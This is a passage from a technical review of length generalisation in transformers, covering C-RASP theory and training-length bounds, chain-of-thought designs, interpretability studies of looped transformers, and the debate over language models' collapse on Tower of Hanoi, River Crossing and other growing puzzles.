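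The two results for two-layer C-RASP don't conflict, because the restricted version can't compare a difference between counts with a constant, so it can't check, for example, that brackets nest at most four deep.

No computable bound exists for unrestricted C-RASP because its programs can encode equations. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, some two-layer program accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve the equation. One of the researchers' examples is x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴, with the solution x = 95,800, y = 217,519, z = 414,560 and w = 422,481. On strings too short to hold a solution, this program behaves exactly like one that rejects everything. A computable bound would therefore give a general method for deciding whether such equations have solutions, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists.

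Every C-RASP program can be learned with a long enough training length, but no procedure can compute a sufficient length from the program's size alone.

A program with only positive coefficients can check whether a count reaches a threshold but can't subtract one count from another, so it can't encode equations in this way. The bound for these programs is exponential, and no general bound can be much smaller. For example, the number in the condition "exactly 1,000,000 a's" takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the shortest string that satisfies the condition has a million symbols. Transformers that round their numbers both inside attention and elsewhere recognise the same languages as these programs.

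### How many training examples

Parity with a limit on the number of a's is an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP predictions. A program can list the acceptable counts, 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k, so the task is in C-RASP for every k. But transformers fail to extrapolate on it even at moderate limits such as 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the number of examples required.

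They proved that, for one-layer programs and programs with only positive coefficients, the number of examples needed is at most exponential in program size. The program for limited parity grows in proportion to k, so the number of examples it needs may grow exponentially with k. A program that checks for more than k a's needs only one threshold, whose length in binary grows with the logarithm of k. Transformers extrapolated almost perfectly on that task. This contrast fits the experiments, but an upper bound doesn't prove that limited parity needs a huge training set.

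Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combined the number of training strings, N, with their maximum length, K. For transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding, they proved that, with high probability, the error rate on longer random strings is at most

ρB / (N · a(K)), where ρ = s / (s − 1)

Here, s is the number of different symbols, and B depends mainly on the size of the networks. C is a length such that training on every string up to that length would suffice, and a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with success probability 1/s. The trials represent steps towards a final state of an automaton that compares the trained network with the correct solution. Strings that reach a final state show what happens on longer strings.

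Suppose there are two symbols and C is 20. At K = 20, a(K) is about one in a million, while at K = 40 it is 56%. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of nearly 600,000. In experiments on three families of tasks, longer training strings also greatly reduced the number needed, even when the test strings were five times as long as the training strings. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds predict rates, not realistic amounts of data, because the constants are enormous at ordinary precision.

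### Chains of thought that extend to longer problems

With a chain of thought, a transformer can in principle simulate any computer program. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, proved that this advantage shrinks when the chain must also generalise to longer problems. If the set of symbols is fixed, any task whose chain of thought C-RASP can generate is in TC⁰. Most researchers believe that tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements is outside TC⁰.

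A long chain usually requires a model to copy earlier material and to find the latest value of something that has changed several times, and C-RASP can do neither in general. Kraus and colleagues got around this by giving each position its own "signpost" symbol, which the model can use to refer to it, and by recording changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0 and the chain records three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, a program can work out by counting that the cell's current value is 1. With both devices, a chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and its length grows only in proportion to the input length plus the running time, although larger problems need more signposts.

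A model can extrapolate on parity without signposts if it uses a suitable chain. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", one more word than there are ones, and the last word is the answer. It only has to compare two counts to know when to stop, whereas in an ordinary chain of running sums it has to find the next unread bit at every step. After training on lengths of up to 30, transformers with the counting chain still did well at 60, while those with an ordinary chain failed. For rearrangements of five objects, signposts alone extended accurate answers to 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes helped further. These results are for the best three seeds, which the researchers chose using problems that included some longer than those in training.

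Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, studied when a model trained on step-by-step solutions can solve longer problems than those it was trained on. At each step, the model has to identify which symbols to combine next. In ((1+2)+3)+4, for example, it can look for a pair of brackets containing only two numbers, which it can recognise from five neighbouring symbols. *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason* (2024) shows that if the symbols combined in one step are never more than R places apart, a window of 4R + 1 symbols is enough to decide whether the middle symbol belongs to the next step.

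In long addition, matching digits can be any distance apart, so no single window is enough. Xiao and Liu's more general condition, (n, r)-consistency, allows n windows of r symbols each. Together, the windows must cover all the symbols needed for the next step, and the same contents must lead to the same decision whatever the rest of the problem looks like. Xiao and Liu prove that length generalisation is achievable if the chain of thought meets this condition. The condition concerns the choice of the next step, so a model that writes its whole chain in one sequence may still face the copying problem that Kraus and colleagues describe.

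### Ideal learners and real training

All these guarantees assume that the learner fits its training data perfectly, and those for C-RASP also assume that it is trained on every input up to the training length. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), which uses a similar framework, lists further idealisations, such as a network whose computation doesn't depend on where in the sequence the problem starts. Its guarantees also don't cover rotary positional encodings, which many current language models use.

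Real training differs from this ideal in ways that affect the results. For instance, the theorems can't explain why the addition models of Zhou, Alon and colleagues varied so much with their starting weights. The idealised learner is also eventually right at every length, whereas Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues observe that trained transformers always get worse at long enough lengths. They suggest that perfect generalisation may require infeasibly long training strings.

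Addition lies outside the class, but some transformers have extrapolated on it by relying on index hints or special positional encodings. The theorem doesn't allow for these aids, so the results don't contradict it. Kraus and colleagues regard index hints as an early form of their signposts.

The classes with computable bounds fit the experiments less well than full C-RASP does. Transformers that round inside attention have a bound, but they can't decide whether strings of arbitrary length have more a's than b's, a task on which trained transformers extrapolate well. Full C-RASP includes brackets with limited nesting depth, but none of the smaller C-RASP classes with a bound in the table includes them. Zetzsche and colleagues note that the simplest language of this kind, abab and so on, has a small bound of its own. They leave open whether a broader class could include such languages and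 still have a practical bound.

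## What networks that extrapolate compute inside

Researchers can't infer what a particular trained network does from a guarantee for an idealised learner, so they examine its internal states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Tasks with known intermediate results suit this work best, because researchers can check whether and where those results appear in the network.

Decoding tests whether a value can be read from a network's internal state. The logit lens applies the network's own output layer to an unfinished computation to see what answer comes out. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to read the value. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) points out that decoding shows what information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace part of the internal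 state with the corresponding part from another example and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

### Shortcuts through a shallow network

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps it replaces. Parity is a simple example. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the step-by-step procedure updates its memory four times, but a transformer can get the same answer in one layer. Attention gives each bit a weight of 1/4, which produces their average, 0.75. The average and the string's length give a count of 3, which the rest of the layer converts to "odd". A string of 100 bits also needs only one layer.

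If the layer has memorised the conversion, it can fail on counts that were rare or absent in training. The transformers behaved this way. They were trained on strings in which half the bits were ones on average, and they lost accuracy as the share of ones changed, while an LSTM made no errors.

Every finite automaton has a shortcut that combines neighbouring state transitions in pairs, so its depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. In the paper's experiments, transformers with at most 16 layers learned all 19 tested automata on sequences of 100 symbols, with over 99% accuracy in the best of 20 runs. With so few layers, they can't have processed one symbol per layer, but we can't tell from the scores which shortcut they used.

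Li, Guo and Andreas studied what language models compute when trained to track rearrangements of objects. If a model makes one update per layer, the number of positions from which the state can be decoded should grow steadily from layer to layer, but if it combines moves in pairs, that number should double with each layer. They found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. Some models combined moves in pairs. Others first worked out whether the whole rearrangement amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half the possible answers, and then found the rest by combining moves. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance and sometimes made a large difference to how well it handled long sequences.

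### Longer chains with extra iterations

A looped network seems better suited to step-by-step work, since it applies the same layers at every iteration. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this with a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that link entities through relations such as "teacher of". Given a starting entity and a chain of relations, the model had to name the entity at the end. The input didn't contain the facts, so the model had to store them in its parameters. Following one relation is a hop, and the task horizon is the number of hops.

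All models were trained on chains of up to 12 hops. With extra iterations at test time, looped models trained with six iterations handled up to 14 hops, and those trained with eight handled up to 19. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers did not extrapolate. The looped models also showed overthinking, as their confidence in the correct answer peaked and then declined. Recall, which had helped the convolutional networks, did not solve this problem.

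In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on up to 40 hops had stayed accurate at 80, a much more impressive result. Kohli and colleagues then replaced the model's internal states on a 60-hop chain, one at a time, with states from another chain. Only replacements near the end had much effect on the answer, so the model was inferring it from the last few relations. This was presumably possible because different entities could lead to the same one, so the start of a long chain hardly mattered. The researchers rebuilt the graph so that each relation was a permutation, which never leads from two entities to the same one. The 14-hop and 19-hop results come from this stricter version.

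### Two ways to carry a running state

Liang and colleagues examined the inner workings of two looped transformers, one based on the design of Kohli and colleagues and the other on *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*. They used three tasks:

- In polynomial iteration, each input x changes the running value s to (s · x + 1) mod M. With M = 11, a start of 4 and inputs of 3 and 5, the value goes from 4 to 2 to 0.
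- In finite-state composition, each input selects one of 8 or 16 functions, which determines the next state from the current one.
- Knowledge-graph traversal is the task described above, again with permutations as relations.

Each training input had at most 12 symbols, made up of a starting state and up to 11 operations, and the models learned only from final answers. Both models loop three layers and have no positional encoding. One has recall and runs for as many iterations as there are input symbols. The other, like Kohli and colleagues' model, receives the input only once and was trained with a random number of iterations between two and eight. The designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

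On the knowledge graph, the model with recall always keeps its running state at an end marker after the last relation. At each iteration, the marker's attention moves to the next relation, and the model applies that relation to the current entity. On inputs of 15 symbols, the logit lens decoded the correct entity at the marker every time but almost never at the relations. The researchers then swapped the marker's state between examples of 20 symbols. At the 14th relation, the model applied the recipient's relation to the donor's entity in 95.2% of cases, a result too specific to come from damage to the network alone.

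The model without recall passes its state along the sequence. The entity reached after each hop becomes decodable at the position of that hop's relation, and each iteration makes entities decodable one or two positions further along. On 14-hop chains, the researchers replaced the state at the fifth relation with one from a chain that had a different start but the same relations. This changed the final answer to the other chain's answer in 73.4% of cases.

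Separately trained models with recall also kept a running state at the marker in the other two tasks. The researchers analysed only one trained model per configuration, so it is unclear how much the mechanisms vary between seeds.

### Switching a step off and on

Without a positional encoding, the model with recall needs another way to determine which relation comes next. Liang and colleagues found that a relation's internal state changes after the model has used it. They call the state "live" in the iteration that normally selects the relation and "consumed" two iterations later. They averaged the difference between the live and consumed states over relations 5 to 11, all within the training range. They then changed the state of the 14th relation in 20-symbol inputs when the model should have used it.

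| State of the 14th relation | Correct next entity |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.8% |
| Consumed | 9.4% |
| Consumed, plus the average difference | 93.8% |
| Consumed, plus a random vector of the same size | 9.4% |

The input symbols were the same throughout. With the consumed state, the model skipped the relation and moved to the next. Adding the average difference made the relation selectable again. Because this difference came from positions within the training range, the result is direct evidence that the model reuses the same selection process for later steps. The researchers measured and tested the difference on the same 64 chains, so they showed that it transfers to new positions but did not test whether it transfers to new chains.

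In the model without recall, an entity's state becomes less usable with age, which decoding alone would not have revealed. Five iterations after an entity appeared, the logit lens could still decode it in 96.9% of cases. But when the researchers transplanted this aged state to a later position, the model gave the expected next entity a probability of only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh state. Adding the average difference between fresh and aged states raised the probability to 0.698.

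Swapping states also has a weakness, because a state contains more than the value of interest. When the researchers swapped in a state that represented the same entity but came from a different chain, the probability of the correct next entity still fell from 0.745 to 0.344. A drop in accuracy after a swap is therefore weak evidence about what the state represents, and a change to the specific answer that was predicted is much stronger evidence.

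### Why accuracy collapses on longer chains

The model with recall solved every 12-symbol input, 70.3% of 20-symbol inputs and 1.6% of 30-symbol inputs. The model without recall scored 96.9% at 11 hops, 40.6% at 19 hops and 3.1% at 29 hops, even though the researchers chose the best number of iterations after seeing the results.

One cause is that errors persist. If hₖ is the probability of an error at hop k after a correct start, the probability of completing K hops without an error is

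(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K)

On 21 of 64 chains with 20 symbols, the model with recall made an error early enough for the researchers to check whether it recovered. It never returned permanently to the correct path, and only one of these 21 chains ended with the right answer.

Errors accumulating at a constant rate can't explain the whole collapse. A score of 70.3% after 19 hops implies an error rate of about 1.8% per hop. At that rate, the model would complete 58% of 29-hop chains, far more than the 1.6% it actually completed. The error rate must therefore be higher on longer inputs. It was higher from the early iterations, since the first error in 30-symbol inputs came on average around the eighth iteration, well within the training range.

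Liang and colleagues traced much of this to the end marker. They compared 30-symbol inputs with the same inputs cut to their first 20 symbols. In a transformer of this type, a symbol can draw only on earlier symbols, so the relations shared by both inputs have identical internal states. Only the marker can draw on the ten extra relations. At hops 12 to 19, the model found the correct entity 84.0% of the time in the short inputs and 5.5% in the long ones. When the marker's state in a long input was replaced with its state from the short input at the same iteration, accuracy rose to 83.6%. Relations that the model didn't yet need had evidently corrupted its running state.

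The signal that distinguishes live relations from consumed ones also weakened, from 28.0 at the 11th relation to 9.1 at the 23rd. In the model without recall, average confidence in the running entity fell from 0.98 at hop 5 to 0.71 at hop 16. Extra iterations can't make up for these losses, because they further weaken states the model has already computed.

### Correct answers without the intended steps

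In polynomial iteration, success depended strongly on the modulus M. The table shows which models extrapolated.

| Modulus | 11 | 19 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recall | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Without recall | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The moduli 11, 19 and 29 are prime, so two different running values always lead to different results if the multipliers are non-zero. Running values can merge when the modulus is composite. For example, multiplying either 3 or 8 by 10 gives 30 modulo 50. If all the remaining operations together take two running values to the same answer, a network can treat those values as the same and still answer correctly. Liang and colleagues suggest that this makes extrapolation easier, because the network has less information to preserve. However, the model with recall succeeds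 at modulus 11, so merging isn't necessary.

For modulus 11 and the knowledge graph, the model with recall had decodable running states through most of the computation. It also extrapolated for modulus 50, but the correct states became decodable only near the end. A low decoding score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the network could store a value in a form that its output layer can't decode. Skipping steps wouldn't make the network's method unreliable, because at any length it doesn't need to distinguish values that the remaining operations map to the same result.

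Networks can also reach similar accuracy in different ways when no values merge. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to follow arrows around a ring of 16 nodes, with the arrows listed in random order. One network looped four layers eight times, and the other had 32 separate layers. At a suitable learning rate, the looped network solved the task in all five runs and the other network in four. On four-hop problems, the intermediate nodes became decodable in the looped network one after another, a few layers apart. In the network with separate layers, none was decodable before layer 26, and then all three nodes and the answer became decodable within five layers. The test problems had no more hops than the training problems, so they don't show which method would extrapolate better.

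### A transformer with a proof

Researchers can sometimes replace part of a network with something simple enough to read. For parity, *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) groups the final states of a looped transformer into clusters and replaces the output layer with a table that gives the parity for each cluster. The paper concludes that looped transformers can implement procedures that work at any length, but only for specific types of problem and input.

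Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a transformer so constrained that its parameters are readable from the start. The version for true-or-false expressions has 280 learnable parameters. It evaluates the innermost brackets first, then repeats. For ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), an iteration works as follows:

1. Count +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. The running count shows how deeply each symbol is nested.
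2. Select the deepest expressions, (1 OR 0) and (NOT 0).
3. Within each of them, use attention to add up the symbols at the operator's position.
4. Convert each sum into a value, here 1 in both cases, and leave everything outside these expressions unchanged.

This leaves (1 AND 1), which the next iteration reduces to 1. The network stops when no brackets remain.

Ito and colleagues trained networks on true-or-false expressions with one or two levels of nesting, then tested them on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30. Nine of ten seeds learned the training problems, and those networks got every test expression right, including one with 7,441 symbols. Larger versions were also perfect on arithmetic modulo ten and on ListOps. Standard looped transformers trained on the same true-or-false expressions scored at least 98% at depth 2 but 50% to 61% at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%.

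Most of the algorithm was part of the design, as the table shows.

| Task | Built in | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Find the deepest expressions | Running counts from both ends, and selection of the highest | Which symbols count as +1, −1 or 0 |
| Combine symbols | Attention confined to one innermost expression | Which symbols to combine |
| Calculate values | Rounding of each result to a single symbol | The result for each operator and its inputs |
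| Repeat and stop | Preservation of all other symbols, and a stopping rule | Nothing |

The training targets also followed the procedure, with the answer at the position of the outermost operator and zeros everywhere else. The networks therefore had to learn only a single step, which the design then repeated. This explains how two levels of nesting could be enough. It also limits the method to problems whose structure is explicit. Expressions must be fully bracketed, the order of the inputs must not matter, and the method cannot do long addition with carries.

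The proof is by induction. Each iteration reduces the depth by one without changing the expression's value, so an expression of depth d is fully evaluated after d iterations. However, the proof applies to parameters that the researchers set by hand. The trained networks learned the same bracket weights but often had different attention parameters, so the evidence for those networks is still their test scores.

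Extending the proof to a trained network should require only a finite check, because there are only eight possible innermost true-or-false expressions, ignoring the order of their inputs. If the network finds the deepest brackets and reduces all eight expressions correctly, the same induction applies at every depth. The looped transformers of Liang and colleagues can't be checked this way, because their running states aren't rounded to exact symbols and deteriorate as the input grows.

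## Language models on puzzles of growing size

Researchers who train a network themselves know the size of the largest problem it has seen, but outsiders testing a ready-made language model usually don't. They can use puzzles that are larger than usual, but they can't guarantee that these are larger than any in training, so the test doesn't measure length generalisation in the strict sense.

The score also mixes several abilities. A model may fail on a large puzzle because it has no method, makes a mistake in a long calculation, runs out of space for the answer, or writes the answer in the wrong format. It may succeed by recalling a published solution. On Lissard, a 2024 benchmark of seven repetitive sequence tasks, language models did worse as the sequences grew. The main dispute over what such declines mean began in June 2025.

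### Four puzzles and a collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested language models on four puzzles that can grow while their rules stay the same. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing any disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

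In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a single row swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one piece of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a new order. The table shows the approximate puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed.

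| Puzzle | Size | Moves needed | Collapse in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | n discs | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 discs, 255 moves |
| Checker Jumping | n pieces of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour, 24 moves |
| River Crossing | n pairs | Nearly proportional to n | 3 pairs, 11 moves |
| Blocks World | n blocks | Nearly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

The study mainly compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The study also tested o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, and a program checked each one by replaying every move. Any legal solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest.

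On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero on large ones. Chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the size where accuracy collapsed, although the models mostly had plenty of room to write more.

The number of moves alone can't explain the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer of them. This is plausible, but nobody can check it without the training data.

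The same model sometimes made its first Hanoi error before move 50 with 12 discs, but made more than 100 correct moves with 10. The shortest 12-disc solution begins with the complete 10-disc solution, because the top 10 discs must reach the target peg before the eleventh can move. If the model was following the shortest route, its first error was on a move it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. A fixed error rate per move would produce this difference only by chance.

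### How much space an answer needs

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied within days that the apparent failures of reasoning in the experiments were due to practical limits. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, and Lawsen counted about ten tokens for each Hanoi move. At that rate, the list of moves alone needs the following number of tokens:

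| Discs | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Claude and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens, including their chain of thought. The full solution for 13 discs doesn't fit within that limit, and the solution for 15 discs would need five times the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs.

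But the collapse came at around eight discs, where a full list takes up 4% of the limit. An early version of Lawsen's comment had calculated that models would reach the limit at six or seven discs, assuming that they write out the whole list again after every move. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. He now argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. As evidence, he cites an answer that broke off with the remark that the pattern continues.

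Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made illegal moves long before they ran out of space. With eight discs, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten discs around move 100 of 1,023. Abbreviating a list of moves wouldn't make a move illegal, so their reply is convincing for these sizes. Space may still have mattered a little at ten discs and above, because the prompt asked for a complete list of moves for every solution a model considered, and only six ten-disc lists fit into 64,000 tokens.

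They also reject the idea that randomness in choosing tokens causes the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight discs when it always chose its most likely next token, whereas with the usual randomness it solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and failed at nine. This rules out randomness as the cause, but small errors could still accumulate because a model's most likely next move can also be wrong.

### Impossible crossings and answers as programs

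Lawsen's second objection was right. River Crossing is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, or if there are at most 2k − 1 pairs for a boat that holds k. The original tests included unsolvable puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles but maintain that their conclusion holds, because most models had already failed on the solvable puzzle with three pairs.

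Lawsen also asked for the 15-disc solution as a short program that prints the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The models could therefore state a correct method for a size at which they couldn't list the moves. However, the recursive program for Hanoi is a standard textbook example, so a model could reproduce it from memory without being able to follow it.

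Shojaee and colleagues did not let models use programs to solve the puzzles. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher already has the answer and wants to see how they reach it. The restriction makes no sense for someone who only needs the moves. But a model that can run its own code can solve the Tower of Hanoi at any size for which the computer can print the list of moves, so its score does not measure how many steps it can carry out unaided.

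### Smaller portions and solvable crossings

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep the model from running out of space, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position reached so far. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten discs. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four discs, and in most trials they made legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

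Output length therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment tests the model's original method imperfectly, because a solver that starts from the middle must work out from the position alone which part of the plan comes next, whereas one that writes the whole list can continue a pattern.

On River Crossing, restricting the test to solvable puzzles reversed the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat. Five pairs is the most that a three-person boat can get across.

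The puzzle is easy at any size if the boat holds four. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and these two trips repeat until everyone is across. Each actor stays with their agent, so the safety rule is never broken. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but the method is the same. A larger puzzle can therefore take many more steps than a small one and still be easier.

### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

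Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate planning from execution by putting a solution algorithm in the prompt. This hardly changed the results on Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and they concluded that the models struggle to follow logical steps. The algorithm was the recursive one above for Hanoi, and for Checker Jumping it was a search that tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. Following that search exactly takes far more steps than the solution has moves, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence about execution.

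*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a better test design. Models had to give the first c moves for a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, so the length of the answer varied while the puzzle stayed the same. The rule for choosing the disc was to write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disc moves. Shuffled disc labels prevented models from copying a memorised list. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors add up. This supports the view that language models can lose accuracy on long answers even when they have a method.

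Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, simplified the task further. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In every turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The prompt contains the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only has to execute the plan.

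Without a chain of thought, all but the smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were almost perfect on the first step. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, got through 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. Larger models went much longer without an error than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

The error rate also rose during a run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no mistakes, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed this effect, but reasoning models did not.

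Reasoning models also managed far more steps in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at four steps, while DeepSeek-R1 could do more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. A Hanoi puzzle with eight discs needs only 255 moves, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, because a Hanoi solver has to keep track of every disc rather than one total. The experiment does show that a model can fail on a long task even when each step is easy for it and it doesn't have to find the plan.

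### What newer models can do

If execution is the obstacle, a program outside the model can help by giving it one step at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method to complete a 20-disc Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to the language model covers a single move and returns the new position, which goes into the next call. The system discards answers with warning signs such as a wrong format, and requests each move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

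Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same. The vote then picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps. Fairly small models without a chain of thought were good enough for this. But the outer program supplies the repetition and memory, so the result shows that the whole system can handle a long task and that the model can reliably do one step of it.

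Voting only works if the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this holds on Hanoi but not on Checker Jumping. The tests supplied the best strategy, allowed no tools and asked for one move at a time. On Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step in puzzles of up to 12 discs. On Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time, and on those steps more votes only made the wrong move more likely to win.

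The remedy was to look ahead when repeated answers to a step disagree. The model predicts eight moves from the current position and eight from the one before, and the system takes a vote among these overlapping predictions. The table gives the percentage of Checker Jumping puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Voting on single moves | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20 | 100 |
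| 14 | 224 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 80 |

With voting alone, the model solved every puzzle with 14 pieces of each colour, none with 15 and nearly all with 16. A test that stopped at 15 would have made accuracy appear to collapse as the puzzles grew. The hard steps differed from model to model, which suggests they aren't hard in themselves. GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort, so these scores probably understate what it could do.

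In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles without outside help. GPT-5 Pro had the best overall score, solving about 80% of all the puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro solved over 70%. On the Tower of Hanoi, every model passed the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed that level, though it passed all six levels on logic puzzles.

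Utsho and colleagues infer from the sudden drops that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, since they expect a true algorithm to decline gradually. Their own formula contradicts this expectation because, as they note, the length of a Hanoi solution doubles with each disc, so even a small constant error rate produces a sharp fall. They also count unreadable or unfinished answers as collapses, whereas Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

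The limits from 2025 are therefore out of date. By early 2026, models given a strategy and an outer program could carry out hundreds of Checker Jumping moves, whereas earlier models working alone had failed at 24. Stronger models have since replaced all of those named here, so the thresholds reported here shouldn't be taken as the limits of current models.

### Puzzles with a known training range

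Training models on known sizes of the same puzzles removes some of the uncertainty. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, T5-small (60 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), on sizes 1 to 7 of the four puzzles. They then tested the models on sizes 8 to 10, an extrapolation factor of about 1.4. Each model had to predict the next position from the current one and the goal, and then continue from its own prediction.

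Only Blocks World produced real evidence of length generalisation. T5-small, pretrained on ordinary text, solved 97.3% of new puzzles within the training range and 81.0% of larger ones. Its accuracy was 84% at eight and nine blocks and 75% at ten. The larger puzzles needed only modestly longer solutions, averaging 8.7 moves compared with 5.9 in the training range.

The models scored about 0% on larger sizes of the other three puzzles, but they hadn't learned these puzzles at the training sizes either, so the low scores are not failures to extrapolate. On Hanoi, the best model solved one of nine held-out puzzles, and that one had a single disc. Its few correct answers on Checker Jumping were all for puzzles that were already solved at the start.

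Mannem and colleagues attribute the Hanoi result to the exponential length of the solutions and to the lack of a recursive method. A shortage of training data is another possible cause. There are only six ways to choose the starting and target pegs, so sizes 1 to 7 provide 42 puzzles, of which 33 were available for training.

GPT-2 did worse on Blocks World, scoring 21% to 25% on puzzles in the training range and 0% on larger ones. The researchers attribute this to the order of the input. The current position comes before the goal, and GPT-2 can only draw on earlier text, so it has to process the position without knowing where the blocks should go. A simple test would be to place the goal first.

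The recursive plan can also be part of the training format. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) breaks Hanoi into a stack of instructions and gives the model one at a time. The model replaces "move three discs" with three instructions: move two discs aside, move the largest, and move the two back on top. It then receives the next instruction, and so on until only single moves remain. The prompt stays short however tall the tower is. But every new instruction gets a number, and these numbers pass 1,500 for ten discs, so larger towers still involve numbers that a model trained on small towers hasn't seen.

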